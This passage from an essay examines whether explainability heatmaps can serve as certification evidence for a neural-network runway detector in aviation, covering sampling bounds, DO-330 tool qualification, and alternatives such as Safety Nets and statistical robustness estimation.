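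This is less of a problem for testers of conventional software. One of Fresz and colleagues' interviewees referred to the "uniformity hypothesis", which holds that the result of a test on one input applies to a whole group of similar inputs. For the warning light that comes on when two altitude readings differ by more than 200 feet, a test at 250 feet is also evidence of what happens at 300 feet, because the code handles both the same way. With a neural network, nobody knows which images belong in the same group.

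### Why the bound is not a failure rate

The strictest aviation target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Comparing the 1 percent figure with this target does not show how far the explanations fall short, because the target limits how often a dangerous event happens per hour of flight, while the 1 percent is a share of outputs. Many of those outputs may be correct, since the detector finds the runway whenever the taxiway is there.

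Engineers need several more numbers to get from heatmaps to an error rate per flight hour. Suppose the detector depends on a spurious feature in 1 percent of approaches, the feature causes an error in one of every thousand of these, and an independent position check misses one in a thousand of those errors. The result is one undetected error in 100 million approaches, or five per billion flight hours if there is one approach every two hours. The heatmaps provide only the 1 percent figure, and the other two probabilities have to come from tests, operating data and the design of the check.

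Producing a very large number of heatmaps could not support the target either. Bounding a rate at one in a billion would take about three billion independent images with no failures. At one second per explanation, roughly the speed of the faster HSIC setting, one computer would need 95 years to process them, and collecting the images would be even harder.

Testing can't demonstrate such a rate for conventional software either, but conventional software has a complete trace. The applicant substitutes a sample of explanations for that trace, and the sample is incomplete.

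### What reviewers notice and what tests miss

The fourth premise is that the reviewer notices the spurious features that the heatmaps reveal. In the trials described earlier, people who had not been warned about a spurious feature seldom rejected the faulty model. A reviewer who has seen 200 heatmaps with bright runways may not look closely at the next one. If the method reveals half of the spurious cases and the reviewer notices half of those, only a quarter are found, and the bound is 4 percent. An authority could measure how often the reviewer notices faults by mixing in heatmaps from detectors with planted faults and counting how many the reviewer catches.

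Explanations can supplement testing. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) proposes treating a trained model as a set of detailed software requirements. Tests of the model could then meet most of the verification objectives for such requirements, but would not solve the problems of traceability and coverage. A heatmap doesn't solve them either, because it links pixels to an output rather than a requirement to code.

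A heatmap can raise suspicion about a correct answer, such as a detection that depends on the taxiway. Once the test set includes enough airfields without taxiways, the tests reveal this fault on their own and the heatmap adds much less. Explanations are therefore most useful for identifying missing tests.

### Finding defects, corroborating, standing alone

Engineers can use explanations in certification in three ways, which require very different levels of trust.

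Finding defects is the least demanding use of an explanation. When a heatmap suggests that a model relies on the taxiway, engineers can test this directly on altered images. If the test confirms the fault, it no longer matters whether the heatmap was faithful. Checking a false alarm takes them an afternoon. No comparable test can confirm a heatmap that shows no defect, because the engineers would have to replace every feature it might have missed.

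This is why a revealed fault counts for more than a clean result. Suppose engineers think there is a 20 percent chance that the detector relies on a spurious feature. Their heatmap review would expose this reliance half the time and raise a false alarm for 10 percent of sound detectors. An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 20 to 56 percent, and a direct test can then confirm or rule out the fault. After a clean review, the probability falls only to 12 percent and stays there. Finding and repairing one fault also doesn't show that no others remain.

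In the *corroborating* role, explanations support a claim that rests mainly on other evidence. In *Towards certification*, Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) describe a ten-step procedure for validating neural networks at Airbus. Explainability is the eighth step. Their example network predicts how close parts of a fuselage are to six kinds of structural failure, using 26 inputs such as loads and positions. They rank the inputs by shuffling each one's values among the test cases and measuring how much the network's error grows. In their illustration, three inputs clearly stood out. An engineer who knows the structure should be able to justify the highest rankings.

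The ranking also helps in the search for combinations of inputs where errors cluster. With 26 inputs there are about 67 million combinations to examine, so it is useful to know where to start. Shuffling may improve the predictions if the network relies on a misleading input, so Lacasa and colleagues are not quite right that it can never reduce the error. Such an improvement would be worth investigating.

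ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, already gives explanations a similar role. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing whether a model's decisions depend on relevant data or on artefacts, and such an analysis can become a pass/fail criterion in validation. Explanations are most useful for corroborating test results when the two kinds of evidence could fail for different reasons. If engineers compute heatmaps only for the images in the test set, both kinds will miss whatever those images leave out.

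In the last role, explanations would be the *primary evidence* for a claim, with nothing else supporting it. The applicant's argument requires explanations to play this role, which depends on all five premises being true. With current methods, an applicant could not establish the first premise, and the sampling bound would remain loose even if the explanations were perfect.

### When the tool itself needs qualification

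The role also determines whether the explanation software needs approval. As *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains, DO-178C distinguishes development tools, which can introduce errors into airborne software, from verification tools, which can only fail to detect them. A company that relies on a tool's output without fully checking it by hand must qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330.

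Xplique would be a verification tool, because computing a heatmap doesn't change the detector. It needs no qualification if engineers use it only to look for faults and confirm each one with a separate test, or if the heatmaps only illustrate a conclusion that other evidence already supports, because in both cases they don't rely on its output. But if the applicant wants to skip some tests because the heatmaps were clean, the authority would have good reason to ask for qualification. Checking the output by hand instead is not realistic, because it would mean working out a deep network's Sobol indices without a computer.

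Tool qualification has five levels, from TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5. A tool that can miss errors but cannot introduce them normally falls under TQL-5. For software of assurance level A or B, it moves up to TQL-4 if the applicant uses it to justify leaving out other verification or development work. EASA does not yet accept neural networks at those assurance levels, so TQL-5 probably applies for now. TQL-5 mainly requires the applicant to specify precisely what the tool does for its user, and to show through tests that the tool meets those requirements in the environment where the applicant runs it.

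A requirement for the Sobol method might specify the grid, baseline, mask type, number of model calls and maximum difference from the exact index. Engineers could then test the software on functions with known answers. For example, it should return first-order indices of 1/3 and total indices of 2/3 for the product of two inputs with masks of 0 or 1. Engineers would also have to freeze the software versions and list known problems.

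The user of a tool is fully responsible for qualifying it, and each qualification applies to only one application, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021). A supplier can help by providing a qualification kit, which may contain the requirements, user instructions, error messages and test reports. Xplique's developers could write such a kit once, but each applicant, such as an aircraft maker or a railway company, would need to adapt it and qualify Xplique for its own application.

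All this would show that Xplique computes what its documentation describes, but not that the result can be used to answer the safety question. Even a flawless, qualified implementation of Guided Backpropagation would produce maps that hardly change when someone randomises the detector's last layer. To rely on clean heatmaps, the applicant would also need a measured rate of missed faults, like the share s above.

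Explanation methods that are themselves trained, such as sparse autoencoders, would be harder to qualify because their behaviour comes partly from data. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Dmitriev and colleagues, who found that DO-330 needs adjusting for machine learning, including for data management and training.

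### The case for explanations, and the alternatives

The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 fell roughly into two groups. Some expected explanations to have little influence on certification, either because authorities would rely on performance thresholds or because explanations of complex systems could never be robust and complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a technique that finds defects belongs in it. Even they saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all interviewees thought explainability could not be measured, or not without user studies. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own networks, but the second group's argument is sound as long as it is limited to finding defects.

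Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) go further in *Explainable AI*. They argue that certification should move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", because a model that has learned the right mechanism is more likely to work in untested conditions. Under their framework, engineers would compare explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws. They would also monitor how explanations change under unusual conditions, which might reveal a failure before accuracy drops, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

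The first part suits an airflow model better than a runway detector, which has no conservation law to check against. The other two are hypotheses that engineers could test by counting how often an unstable heatmap precedes an error. Vinuesa and colleagues give no example of a certified component, and they warn that some explanations create a false sense of understanding.

They also compare explainability with structural inspection, but they could make more use of the comparison. Inspectors who look for cracks in aircraft parts know how often their equipment misses one because they have tested it on parts with cracks of known size. Explanation methods would need the same kind of test, with faults of known kinds and sizes, before a result showing no faults could count as similarly strong evidence.

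Another response is to avoid opaque models. Rudin urged this in a 2019 article that Vinuesa and colleagues cite, and several of the interviewees in the 2024 study wanted simple, readable models wherever possible. Sridhar and colleagues include this preference in a scheme for level D, the lowest assurance level that still has a safety effect. Their scheme requires the least validation for linear models, more for decision trees, and the most for neural networks. A readable model may not be available for camera images, but in the runway system only the stages that find the runway and its features need a neural network, and ordinary geometry can do the rest.

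Statistical evidence does not rely on explanations. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a framework in which an authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and a range of inputs. A tool, RoMA, then makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each one, and fits a normal distribution to these values. It uses the fitted curve to estimate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates came within 1 percent of exact counts.

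This approach measures failures directly, which heatmaps do not. It is weakest in the tail of the curve, where rare failures lie, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal distribution doesn't always fit. Lacasa and colleagues similarly found that a normal curve underestimated how often their structural network made very large errors, some of which made a part look much safer than it was. Small alterations to existing images also can't show what happens when a taxiway is missing.

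Where engineers can list every input, they can do better than either approach. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, work with simplified collision-avoidance systems in which a large table gives the right advice for every combination of inputs. They train neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory, test them on every entry, and store the entries the networks get wrong. In operation, the system checks the stored entries first and uses a network only if it finds no match. For the vertical system, which has about 36 million entries, the networks were right 98 percent of the time on average, and the stored entries corrected the rest. Even if a network relied on a spurious input, it would do no harm at the inputs listed in the table, so no explanation would be needed there. For inputs between entries, the system uses the nearest entry,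 so the guarantee depends on how fine the table is.

Safety Nets also have a connection with Toulouse through Gabreau and Pagetti, who both took part in DEEL's certification workgroup. They were among the researchers who introduced the idea in 2021, using formal verification as evidence. The approach does not carry over to the runway detector because nobody has a table of correct answers for all possible photographs, and no computer could store one.

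### Approvals and projects so far

The clearest precedent in aviation did not use explanations. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show compliance and recorded the agreement in an approved *issue paper*, which the FAA uses to settle how its rules apply to something new. Collins submitted evidence on the network's design and intended use, its training data and training process, and its test results.

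The precedent is limited because the function has assurance level D, the pilot can ignore its advice, and an approved issue paper settles the method of compliance without approving a product. In the Collins case, engineers can also compare the network with the algorithm it replaces on as many inputs as they like, an advantage the runway detector lacks.

The FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should define requirements and provide evidence: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity and completeness of the data. Sensitivity, the change in output when the input changes slightly, comes closest to what attribution methods compute, but engineers can measure it without a heatmap. In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. They mention heatmaps as one way to meet EASA's explainability requirements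 but name no project that had used them to do so.

Work by Valentin and colleagues at Stanford comes closest to the applicant's argument, although it is a research demonstration, not an application to an authority. They trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway, using LARDv2, a successor to the LARD dataset with images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They then used dictionary learning to break the network's activations into 512 concepts, called atoms. An atom counts as "contentful" if it is active about equally often in images from all four sources, and "stylistic" if it is active more often in some sources than others. The dividing line is the median, so half the atoms fall into each group.

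By Valentin and colleagues' measure, 82 percent of the network's reliance was on contentful atoms. They regard this as evidence that the network uses the runway's structure rather than the look of a particular simulator. But a second network, trained without a pretrained model, scored 80 percent, a difference within the variation between runs. Its typical error on test images was 3.2 pixels, against 1.9 for the first. They acknowledge that the explanation score did not distinguish the better network from the worse one, though an ordinary test did.

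Another weakness is that the score counts atoms that are equally active in every patch of the image, probably as contentful. These atoms have no effect on the result, because the network finds a corner by comparing patches with one another.

Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that checks during operation whether enough of the expected atoms are active. Using only 34 atoms, it ranked a random image with a runway above a random image without one 96 percent of the time. The images without a runway were crops that left out all four runway corners, so the test shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, but not that it would flag a detection made for the wrong reason.

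For the taxiway problem, the definition of "contentful" matters most. Taxiways appear in both simulator and satellite images. An atom that responds to them would probably be active about equally often in all four, and a network that depended on it would get a better score.
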